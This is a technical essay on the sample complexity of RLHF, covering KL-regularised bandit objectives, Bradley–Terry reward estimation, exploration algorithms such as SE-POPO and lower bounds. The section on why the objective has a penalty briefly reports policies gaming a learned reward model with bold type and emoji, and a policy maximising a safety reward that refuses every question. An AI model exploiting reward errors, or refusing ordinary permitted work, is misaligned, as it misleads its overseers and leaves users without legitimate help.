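# Sample complexity of RLHF as a KL-regularised contextual bandit and as a preference game

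## The mathematical model: prompts, responses, comparisons and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour instead of a reward function written by an engineer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces its modern form to two research groups that independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours in 2011. The name appeared about ten years later.

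*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe for language models, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to score well with the reward model, while a penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned version it had started from.

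Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters how many the method needs and which responses the labellers should see. Answering either question requires a mathematical model of the process, usually a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a situation, takes one action, gets feedback on that action alone, and then moves on to a new situation. Ouyang and colleagues called their set-up a bandit environment because each episode ended after one prompt, one response and one reward.

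### One round: a prompt, two responses, a random bit

Each round begins with a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution d0. A policy π is a language model treated as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A response a is a whole text and counts as a single action, although the model produces it token by token. Treating each token as a step would make the problem a Markov decision process instead. The learner picks two responses to the same prompt, a1 and a2, and sends them to a preference oracle. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines the oracle's answer as a random bit y, equal to 1 when a1 wins and 0 when a2 wins, so the same pair can get different answers if it is sent twice.

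Real labels do vary in this way. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The model represents disagreement between people with different tastes and wavering by one person in the same way, as randomness in y.

Most of the theory adds an assumption about where the probabilities come from. Under the Bradley–Terry model every response has a reward r(x,a), and

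P(a1 beats a2 given x) = σ(r(x,a1) − r(x,a2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of winning. If three responses have rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the third beats the first in 69% of comparisons and the second in 62%, so a single label is weak evidence of which response is better. The model also rules out cyclic preferences, since rewards always put the responses in one order.

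Preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves them unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The scale of the reward does affect them. Theorists often put rewards between 0 and 1, which caps the strongest possible preference at σ(1), or 73%. Two independent labels on the same pair could then agree at most 61% of the time, well below the agreement that OpenAI measured. A realistic range is wider than 1, so it matters how a bound depends on the range. Zhao and colleagues allow rewards up to a limit B, and their sample sizes for preference data include a factor of e^B.

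### The regularised value and the policy that maximises it

Training starts from a reference policy π0, the model as it stands before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has drifted from it on a given prompt:

KL(π‖π0 | x) = Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / π0(a|x) ).

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite if π ever produces a response that π0 never would. The learner's objective, the regularised value, is expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

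J(π) = E_{x∼d0} [ E_{a∼π} r(x,a) − (1/η) KL(π‖π0 | x) ].

The number η is an inverse penalty weight, so a larger η means a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

A short calculation finds the best policy exactly. Fix a prompt and define

π_r(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(η r(x,a)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_a π0(a|x) exp(η r(x,a)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,a) = (1/η) log( π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x) ) + (1/η) log Z(x). Substitute this into J. The terms in π0 cancel, and what remains for the prompt x is

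(1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_r | x).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_r, known as the Gibbs policy, is the unique maximiser. Rafailov and colleagues give the same derivation in different notation. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) states the result in the notation used here, with (1/η) log Z(x) as the best attainable value. If π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward, then the suboptimality of any other policy π, ε = J(π*) − J(π), is exactly 1/η times its average KL divergence from π*.

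To illustrate the role of η, suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three responses above, so the best response is the least likely.

| Response | Reference policy | Reward | Gibbs policy, η = 1 | Gibbs policy, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.020 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.978 |

At η = 1 the optimal policy is a mild correction of the reference policy, while at η = 10 it nearly always picks the third response. A policy that always picks the third response has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 10, about 2.3. Its value is only 0.002 below the optimum at η = 10, but at η = 1 it is −1.30, far below the reference policy's 0.37.

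A published bound is informative only if its ε is smaller than the gap between the untrained model's value and the optimum. Here, the best value at η = 1 is 0.405 and the untrained model is within 0.035 of it, so the untrained model already meets a guarantee of ε = 0.05. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, implies that this gap is never more than η/8.

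### Why the objective has a penalty

The main reason for the penalty is that the learner has only an estimate of the true reward, and this estimate is reliable only for responses like those that labellers compared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for language models, justified the penalty as a way to keep the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same reason: without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that use bold type and emoji throughout their answers because the learned reward happens to favour both.

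The other reason for the penalty would hold even with a perfect reward model. Maximising reward alone leads to a policy that always gives the same top-scoring response to a given prompt. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a policy maximising a "safety reward" tends to refuse every question. The Gibbs policy stays random and keeps some probability on everything the reference policy could produce, so it preserves variety and whatever good qualities the reward leaves out. In the 2019 paper's experiments on continuing a text in a given style, labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

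The doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about good text and the reward as evidence. The Gibbs formula then has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(η r) as the likelihood. Under this interpretation, KL-penalised training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, and the penalty is part of that inference rather than an ad hoc fix. This explains the form of the objective but not how strong the evidence should be, so η must still be chosen.

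### What earlier theory aimed at

Learning from comparisons is older than RLHF for language models. In the dueling bandit problem, which Yue and colleagues studied in 2012, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. For versions with prompts or other contexts, theorists often sought the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any rival. Later work added rewards and longer tasks. Xiong and colleagues trace this work from problems small enough to list every state, through the first online results for general reward classes in 2022, to provably efficient learning from fixed preference data in 2023.

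Almost all of the reward-based work studied how to find the policy with the highest reward, with no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. In the example above, that policy chooses the third response with probability 1, whatever the value of η. Under the KL-regularised objective, this is nearly optimal at η = 10 but poor at η = 1. A bound for the unpenalised objective therefore does not carry over to the one practitioners optimise, and it cannot show whether the penalty lets them learn from fewer samples.

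Xiong and colleagues gave the first finite-sample analysis of the penalised problem, covering three ways of collecting data. In offline learning, the labelled comparisons are fixed before training starts. In online learning, the learner begins with no comparisons and sends new pairs to the oracle as its policy improves. In hybrid learning, it begins with an existing dataset and then adds new comparisons. Meta's LLaMA 2 project was hybrid. Xiong and colleagues report that it started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

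Papers differ on what counts as offline or online. PPO with a fixed reward model generates new responses throughout training but uses no new human labels. Xiong and colleagues call this offline, whereas Zhao and colleagues list PPO among the online algorithms. Xiong and colleagues' usage is the relevant one for someone budgeting labels.

The main theorems of the 2023 analysis assume a reward that is linear in known features, and the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², no better than the rate without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues later showed that the penalty permits a rate of 1/ε once ε is small enough.

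### The terms in which theorists state their guarantees

*Sample complexity* is the number of labelled comparisons a method needs to reach suboptimality ε with high probability. To halve ε, a method whose sample complexity grows as 1/ε² needs four times as many labels, and one whose sample complexity grows as 1/ε needs twice as many. The theorems count independent comparisons, and real datasets contain fewer of these than they do labelled pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, but the pairs from each prompt were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass.

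*Regret* is the sum of the suboptimalities over all rounds of data collection. A learner that stays 0.05 short of the optimum for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 50. If its shortfall in round t is instead 1/t, its regret after 1,000 rounds is about 7.5 and grows logarithmically. Each round involves two responses, which may come from different policies, and authors differ on whether both count. Wang and colleagues count only the suboptimality of the policy that the learner means to keep. Xiong and colleagues bound both that quantity and the average over the two policies, which is the fairer measure when real users see both responses.

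*Coverage* describes how well the data represent the responses of the policy one wants to learn. One measure is the ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the example at η = 10, the optimal policy gives the third response 9.8 times as often as the reference policy does, so data from the reference policy contain few examples of it. The ratio can be far larger for language models. Xiong and colleagues cite training runs in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25, which means that the trained model's responses were, on a geometric average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times likelier than before. Zhao and colleagues also use a ratio of errors, which compares how wrong a reward estimate can be on any one response with its average error over the reference policy's responses. When the reward is linear in d features,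 a well-chosen reference policy keeps the square of that ratio to the order of d, however many responses exist.

*Realisability* is the assumption that the true reward, or the true preference function, belongs to the class of functions the learner searches. It fails, for example, if labellers prefer medium-length answers but the learner considers only rewards that rise or fall steadily with length. More comparisons cannot fix this, because no reward in the class is correct.

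The *eluder dimension* measures how often reward functions that agree on past data can still disagree on new data. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the disagreement between two candidate reward functions on a new response is divided by the square root of a small constant plus the sum of their squared disagreements on past data. The uncertainty of the new response is the largest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. The dimension is the sum of the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, along the worst possible sequence of responses. With preference data, the difference in reward between two responses replaces the reward of a single response. If every response has its own unrelated reward, past data give no information about unseen responses, and the dimension is at least of the order of the number of responses, which is too large to be useful for text. If the reward is linear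 in d features, little uncertainty remains once the data have covered d directions, and the dimension is about d times a logarithm.

### Converting between notations

Authors do not agree on a symbol for the penalty, and one letter can stand for opposite things.

| Source | Penalty as written | η in the 1/η convention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | (1/η) KL | the same η | 10 stays 10 |
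| Xiong and colleagues | η KL | 1 divided by their η | 0.1 becomes 10 |
| Rafailov and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | β KL | 1/β | 0.1 becomes 10 |
| Papers that write τ for the weight | τ KL | 1/τ | 0.05 becomes 20 |

Xiong and colleagues also use β, but for the size of an uncertainty bonus unrelated to the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues write Q for the regularised value J. Converting the notation correctly does not make two experiments comparable, because the Gibbs policy depends on η and the reward only through their product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling η. Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1 therefore means η = 10 relative to the scale of the reward in their data. A theorem for rewards between 0 and 1 applies only after rescaling both the reward and η and adjusting the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model to match.

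## Estimating a reward from pairwise comparisons

The learner holds n labelled comparisons (x, a1, a2, y) and looks for the reward that best explains them. Under the Bradley–Terry model a candidate reward r gives every label a probability, and its log-likelihood is

ℓ(r) = Σ [ y log σ(r(x,a1) − r(x,a2)) + (1 − y) log σ(r(x,a2) − r(x,a1)) ].

The maximum-likelihood estimator r̂ is the candidate with the largest ℓ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method as the canonical way to build a reward model, with the candidates represented by a neural network.

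If all the labels concern one pair, the estimator converts a win rate into log-odds. A response that wins 69 of 100 comparisons gets an estimated reward lead of log(69/31), or 0.80. A response that wins all 100 has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the lead grows. Xiong and colleagues therefore search only among rewards of bounded size, and the bound, B, has a large effect on their guarantee.

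### What comparisons cannot identify

Since labels depend only on differences in reward, no number of them can distinguish r from r + c, where c(x) is a shift that depends on the prompt alone. The shift leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged:

π0(a|x) exp(η r(x,a) + η c(x)) / Σ_b π0(b|x) exp(η r(x,b) + η c(x)) = π_r(a|x),

because exp(η c(x)) cancels. The regularised value of every policy rises by the same amount, the average of c(x) over prompts, so suboptimality does not change either.

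The shift does matter when comparing scores across prompts, since a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show which answer is better. Researchers often fix the shift by setting the reference policy's average reward to zero on each prompt. In a linear model, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. Its weight therefore cannot be estimated from the comparisons, but it is not needed to choose a policy.

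Shifting the reward leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged only if the shift is the same for all responses to a prompt. Suppose labellers compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short one with a long one. If the reward class gives every response its own reward, then adding one constant to the rewards of all short answers and another to those of all long answers doesn't change the likelihood. But if the constants differ, it changes how the Gibbs policy divides probability between short and long answers.

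Differences also remove the normalising constant Z(x) from the formula that links rewards to policies:

r(x,a1) − r(x,a2) = (1/η) [ log( π_r(a1|x)/π0(a1|x) ) − log( π_r(a2|x)/π0(a2|x) ) ].

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al.) substitutes the right-hand side into the log-likelihood and fits the policy without a separate reward model. It is still maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model.

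### How accurate the estimate is

Take a finite class first, with |R| candidate rewards, one of them true. A lemma used by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared error of r̂'s win probabilities ≤ 4 log(|R|/δ) / n,

where the average is over the distribution that produced the comparisons. In the proof, each label is expected to count against a wrong candidate, by an amount that grows with the square of that candidate's error. The logarithm of |R| is the price of ruling out all the wrong candidates at once, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is at most 8.6 percentage points. For infinite classes, Zhao and colleagues replace |R| by a covering number, the number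 of candidates needed to approximate all the others. Its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) needs the guarantee after every one of T rounds, which adds only log T.

For a linear reward, let r(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ with d known features, where φ has length at most 1 and θ has length at most B. Write z_i for the feature difference φ(x_i,a1_i) − φ(x_i,a2_i) in comparison i, and collect these differences in the matrix

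Σ_D = λI + Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The in-sample error measures how far the estimate θ̂ is from the true θ* on the pairs that labellers saw. The analysis by Xiong and colleagues rests on a bound of the form

λ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + Σ_i ⟨θ̂ − θ*, z_i⟩² ≤ C [ (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ],

where C is a constant and γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)). The number of features d counts what the learner must estimate, and log(1/δ) buys confidence. The small constant λ keeps Σ_D invertible, at a cost of λB². The right-hand side does not grow with n although the sum on the left has n terms, so the average squared error per comparison falls as 1/n.

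For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the estimated reward difference is at most √(zᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ z) times the square root of the right-hand side. The first factor is large when past comparisons rarely varied in the direction z. For example, if the responses in each pair differed only in tone, the learner has learned little about how accuracy affects the reward.

### Why lopsided comparisons teach so little

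The range of the reward does not appear in the finite-class bound, which concerns win probabilities. It appears once the learner converts probabilities into rewards. The slope of the sigmoid at a reward difference z is

σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

which is 1/4 at zero and shrinks like e^(−|z|). Where the slope is small, a tiny error in the probability can hide a large error in the reward. The constant γ is the slope at a difference of B. (Under the assumptions above the difference can reach 2B, which is worse still; the figures below treat B as the largest difference.)

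| Largest difference B | Better response wins | γ | Labels implied by the bound, relative to B = 1 | Labels to measure one pair that far apart, relative to B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00665 | 875 | 30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000454 | 19 million | 4,300 |

The bound requires a number of labels proportional to 1/γ². Estimating the reward difference for the worst pair alone requires a number proportional only to 1/γ, since the large-sample variance of the estimate from n labels is 1/(nγ). The bound therefore overstates the labels needed even for the worst pair, and it also treats every comparison as if it were the worst. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the large-sample variance for a linear reward, which depends on the slope averaged over the pairs in the data. This variance can still grow exponentially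 with the size of the reward, but it is much smaller than γ suggests when the dataset has many pairs with similar rewards.

However, a better proof could not remove all of the difficulty. Suppose the reference model's typical response has reward 0 and two good responses have rewards 9 and 10. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 labels are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5. If labellers only compare each good response with the reference response, the win rates are 99.988% and 99.995%, and the same precision takes about 240,000 labels. Only comparisons between other responses that share features with these two could make up for this.

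### Choosing comparisons that stay informative

Chen and colleagues direct this criticism at online algorithms that draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As the policy improves it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels stop showing how to improve it further. Earlier online guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model all grew exponentially with the reward range, which they write R_max (R below), and whether any algorithm could avoid this was an open question. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, does so by replacing the opponent as training proceeds:

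1. Start with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. For T rounds, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and obtain a label. After each round, refit the policy by maximising the DPO likelihood plus a bonus for its predicted win rate against the opponent.
3. Make an equal mixture of the T policies the new opponent.
4. Repeat until about R such stages are complete, and return the last mixture.

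The bonus encourages exploration, but the removal of the exponential depends on the changing opponent. Let a* be the best response to a prompt, b the opponent's response, and a any response whose reward exceeds b's by at most 1. Chen and colleagues prove that

r(x,a*) − r(x,a) ≤ 20R [ P(a* beats b) − P(a beats b) ].

If a* beats b more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 1/20, because a can beat b at most about 73% of the time. The inequality then holds because no reward gap exceeds R. In the remaining case that matters, all the rewards are close together and the sigmoid is steep, so a shortfall in win rate means a moderate shortfall in reward, provided the opponent is not far behind. A weak opponent is still useful early on, because a policy that beats it reliably must be better by a constant amount. Each stage brings the opponent about one unit of reward closer to the best response,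 and after R stages it is within one unit on most prompts.

The sample complexity is of order d R⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the size of the reward class. The error picks up one factor of R from the conversion above, another from errors accumulating over R stages, and a third from prompts on which the opponent is still poor. Squaring these gives R⁶ per stage, and the R stages bring the total to R⁷. Ignoring constants and taking R to be at least 2, R⁷ falls below e^(2R) at a range of about 6.6 but below e^R only at about 21.5, so the theorem may give no saving for moderate ranges.

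The guarantee has other limitations. The learner must know R to set the number of stages. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d features, which a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward does not satisfy. An appendix replaces d with a quantity related to the eluder dimension, but standard upper bounds on the eluder dimension of sigmoid models grow as the sigmoid flattens, so the exponential dependence could reappear in that quantity. Finally, the theorem targets the policy with the highest reward and needs η to grow faster than √T, so it does not cover the regularised value at a fixed η.

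Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a reward model in place of the labellers. They drew both responses from the current policy, so they did not test the staged schedule, but they did test the underlying diagnosis with plain iterative DPO. The trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

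### Is the exponential factor only in the proofs?

Chen and colleagues consider the factor a real limitation of earlier algorithms, but Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, call it "an artifact of loose analysis". In their algorithm, M-AUPO, a labeller ranks up to K responses per round, and the learner fits a linear reward to the rankings. If every round uses K responses, the suboptimality after T rounds is of order d/√(KT), so reaching suboptimality ε takes about d²/(Kε²) rounds. The leading term contains no exponential in B, although the notation hides powers of B. The proof separates a warm-up period from the later rounds, and Lee and colleagues say the same argument improves the bounds of existing algorithms without any change to the algorithms themselves.

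Part of the disagreement comes from which comparisons the learner makes. In the version of M-AUPO that splits rankings into pairs, the score of each pair is the estimated slope of the sigmoid times the squared uncertainty about the feature difference. At a predicted reward difference of 10, the slope is 0.000045, so the algorithm avoids lopsided comparisons whenever it can. It also avoids near-duplicates, which have a steep slope but almost no feature difference. An algorithm that must always compare against a poor reference response cannot choose its pairs this way. M-AUPO picks from a list of candidate responses. It has no KL penalty, so its rate, too, is for the unregularised problem.

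*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later follow-up to SE-POPO, adds a bonus for feature directions that past comparisons have covered poorly. The theoretical size of the bonus contains 1/γ, and the regret bound again contains a factor exponential in the length of θ*. In practice, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tuned the size of the bonus instead of using the theoretical value. Their method then beat the starting model on 92.8% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 92.4% for Chen and colleagues' method and 91.2% for DPO. Ranking the methods by their theoretical bounds evidently does not predict their results at this scale.

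The same experiments support comparing responses of similar quality. After three iterations, the average reward was 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, and −2.63 when they drew one from the previous policy and one from the starting model. The starting model averaged −7.92. If these scores are log-odds, good responses were about 8 units above that average, well into the flat part of the sigmoid.

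### What ratings and response times would change

Labellers can also score each response on its own. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, for example, they rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhao and colleagues model such a rating as the true reward plus noise. The learner can then use least squares, and the factor 1/γ disappears because the reward doesn't pass through a sigmoid. Ratings also identify the shift between prompts. In the example with rewards 9 and 10, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 around the true reward, eight ratings of each response estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, however poor the reference model is.

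When the reward range is a modest constant, Zhao and colleagues obtain bounds of the same order for ratings and comparisons, so the case for ratings depends on the range being wide. It also depends on people using the scale consistently. A five-point scale also has a flat region, since two excellent answers may both get a 5. Sawarni and colleagues note that explicit scores require more effort from labellers.

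One proposal is to record how long each choice takes as well as the choice itself. In the model, evidence for the better response accumulates at a speed equal to the reward difference, and the labeller decides when it reaches a threshold. As the difference grows from 9 to 10, the win rate barely changes, but the average decision time falls by 10%. When both signals are used, the estimator's variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the reward. The main analysis assumes the threshold and reading time are known, which is easier to defend for the images used in the experiments than for long answers from a language model.

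## How errors in the reward turn into losses for the policy

Once the learner has an estimate r̂ of the true reward r*, it trains the language model towards π̂, the Gibbs policy of r̂. As before, π* is the Gibbs policy of r*. The theory assumes that training reaches π̂ exactly, so every loss comes from errors in the reward estimate. A guarantee has to bound the suboptimality J(π*) − J(π̂), and two ways of doing this differ greatly in how many comparisons they require.

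Below, Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) is the error in the reward, and E_π is the average over prompts and π's responses to them.

### The first analysis: a loss proportional to the error

Let Ĵ be the regularised value computed with r̂ in place of r*. Adding and subtracting Ĵ for both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_{π̂}[Δ] − E_{π*}[Δ] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)].

The last bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Xiong and colleagues, following the methods of ordinary bandit theory, dropped it. Zhao and colleagues summarise how the rest of this argument goes. Replace the two expectations by mean absolute errors, and suppose that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Then

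J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C E_{π0}|Δ| ≤ 2C √(E_{π0}[Δ²]).

The mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the bound on the loss falls as C/√n. Reaching suboptimality ε therefore takes on the order of C²/ε² comparisons. The penalty strength does not appear in this rate.

A small example shows how loose the argument is. Suppose a prompt has two responses with equal true rewards, the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, and η = 10. The optimal policy is then the reference policy. Suppose also that r̂ is too high for one response and correct for the other.

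| Error in one reward | Probability π̂ gives the overrated response | Sum of mean absolute errors under π* and π̂ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.123 | 0.0111 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.056 | 0.0030 |
| 0.025 | 0.56 | 0.027 | 0.0008 |

Halving the error from 0.05 to 0.025 halves the sum of absolute errors but cuts the actual loss to about a quarter.

Most of the slack comes from the absolute values. At an error of 0.05, E_{π̂}[Δ] is 0.031 and E_{π*}[Δ] is 0.025, so their difference is 0.006 and their sum is 0.056. The dropped bracket, which equals −(1/η) KL(π*‖π̂), accounts for another 0.003. An error causes a loss only if the two policies give the overrated response different probabilities. Under the penalty, that difference is proportional to η times the error, so the loss is of the order of η times the error squared.

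### The sharper analysis: a loss proportional to the squared error

The general argument starts from the identity derived earlier, J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*), averaged over prompts. Now move from the true reward to the estimate in a straight line: let r_t = r* + tΔ for t between 0 and 1, and let π_t be the Gibbs policy of r_t. On a single prompt, π_t is proportional to π* exp(ηtΔ), so its loss is

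L(t) = t E_{π_t}[Δ] − (1/η) log E_{π*}[exp(ηtΔ)].

To differentiate this, note that E_{π_t}[Δ] changes at the rate η Var_{π_t}(Δ), the variance being over responses to the prompt. The two terms in E_{π_t}[Δ] cancel, which leaves L′(t) = ηt Var_{π_t}(Δ). Since L(0) = 0, integrating and averaging over prompts gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ t E_x[Var_{π_t}(Δ)] dt ≤ η E_{π_s}[Δ²] for some s between 0 and 1.

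The inequality is the central lemma of Zhao and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues also base their regret bounds on it. The policy π_s is the Gibbs policy for a mixture of the estimated and true rewards. In the example with an error of 0.05, the right-hand side is between 0.0125 and 0.0156, four or five times the actual loss. If we keep the variance and the factor t, the bound falls to (η/2) Var_{π_s}(Δ), or about 0.003.

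The variance also suits preference data because the prompt-dependent shift that comparisons cannot identify does not change it. A comparison measures the difference in reward between two responses, a1 and a2. If these are independent draws from the same policy, the variance of Δ is half the mean squared error in that difference.

The lemma requires the error to be small under π_s, which nobody can compute without knowing r*. If the error has the same sign everywhere, it only needs to be small under π̂ or π*, depending on the sign. When r̂ never falls below r*, raising t moves probability towards the responses with the largest errors, so the mean squared error is greatest at t = 1, under π̂. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this version, with a bonus that makes the estimates optimistic. When r̂ never exceeds r*, probability moves the other way,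 and a small error under π* is enough. Overestimates therefore help a learner that collects new data, since it can sample from π̂. With a fixed dataset, it is better to underestimate, because the data then need to cover only π*.

### From squared error to a number of comparisons

Since the squared error falls as 1/n, the loss now falls as η/n, and reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of η/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000,000 when η = 10 and ε = 0.001.

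Those dropped factors are large. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class R of candidate rewards, and suppose, ideally, that both responses in every comparison come from π_s. The mean squared error in the win probabilities is at most 4 log(|R|/δ)/n, as shown earlier. Dividing by the square of the sigmoid's smallest slope, 0.197, converts this into an error in reward differences, and the lemma then gives

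J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 26 η log(|R|/δ) / n.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing ε = 0.001 takes about 4.8 million comparisons under the sharper analysis and about 1.9 billion under the first, with equally favourable assumptions. This is a reduction by a factor of about 400, but 10,000 would still be a poor figure to budget for.

Real data never come from exactly π_s, but they can come from a policy close to it. If η|Δ| is at most 1 for every response, all the policies π_t give each response the same probability up to a constant factor, so data from any of them suffice. Zhao and colleagues meet this condition by collecting a second batch of comparisons from a policy trained on the first.

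### A lower bound for every method

Could a cleverer method need even fewer labels? Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it could not. For any ε below 1/256, any η above 4 and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least a constant times

min( η log N / ε, log N / ε² )

labels to reach suboptimality ε, where N is the covering number of the reward class. The bound holds for ratings as well as for comparisons.

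The hard problem has M equally likely prompts, each with two responses to which the reference policy gives equal probability. For each prompt, an independent coin flip decides which response has reward c and which has reward 0. The class contains 2^M reward functions, one for each set of coin flips, so log N is of order M. Learning about one prompt doesn't help the learner with any other.

The argument has three steps:

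1. The better response wins a comparison with probability of about 1/2 + c/4. Telling which one it is takes of the order of 1/c² comparisons on that prompt, and M/c² over all prompts.
2. A learner with far fewer labels gives the better response a probability of at most 1/2 on a constant fraction of the prompts. On each of these it loses at least (1/η) log cosh(ηc/2), which is the loss from splitting the probability evenly.
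3. The adversary picks the smallest c for which this loss still exceeds ε, since a small gap is the hardest to detect.

For small v, log cosh v is about v²/2, so when ηc is small the loss is about ηc²/8. The adversary then needs c² of order ε/η, and M/c² becomes ηM/ε. For large v, log cosh v is close to v − log 2, so the loss is nearly c/2. The adversary then needs c of order ε, and M/c² becomes M/ε². *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the same function to treat both cases in one argument and extends the two rates to problems with many steps.

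Zhao and colleagues switch between the two cases at ε = 1/(64η). Their conditions on ε and η keep the gap c below 1/4, as the proof requires. At η = 10 the switch is at about 0.0016, so a target of 0.001 falls in the fast-rate case. The constant in their proof for ratings is small, so at these values the proof shows only that the learner needs about five ratings per prompt. The lower bound establishes how the number of labels grows for the worst problem in a class, but a problem in which the prompts share features can be much easier.

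### Where the fast rate ends

When η exceeds 1/ε, η/ε is larger than 1/ε² and the penalty gives no statistical advantage. The table shows why, using the loss from splitting the probability evenly on a prompt where one response is better by a given gap.

| η | Loss at a gap of 0.1 | Loss at a gap of 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00031 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.0120 | 0.0031 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.0431 | 0.0181 | 2.4 |
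| 1,000 | 0.0493 | 0.0243 | 2.0 |

With a strong penalty, the optimal policy favours the better response only slightly, so a policy that splits the probability evenly loses little, and halving the reward gap cuts that loss to a quarter. At η = 1,000, the penalty is so weak that the optimal policy picks the better response almost every time. Splitting the probability evenly then loses about half the gap, as it would without a penalty.

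For a given η, a learner moves from the slow regime to the fast one as its data grow. Liu calls 1/η the temperature and says the change happens when the error in the learned values falls below it. In the bandit problem this error shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss falls as 1/√n up to about η² comparisons and as η/n after that. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the change comes after about 100 comparisons at η = 10 and about a million at η = 1,000. A developer with a weak penalty and a modest dataset may never reach the fast regime.

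### Multi-armed bandits: both regimes nearly exact

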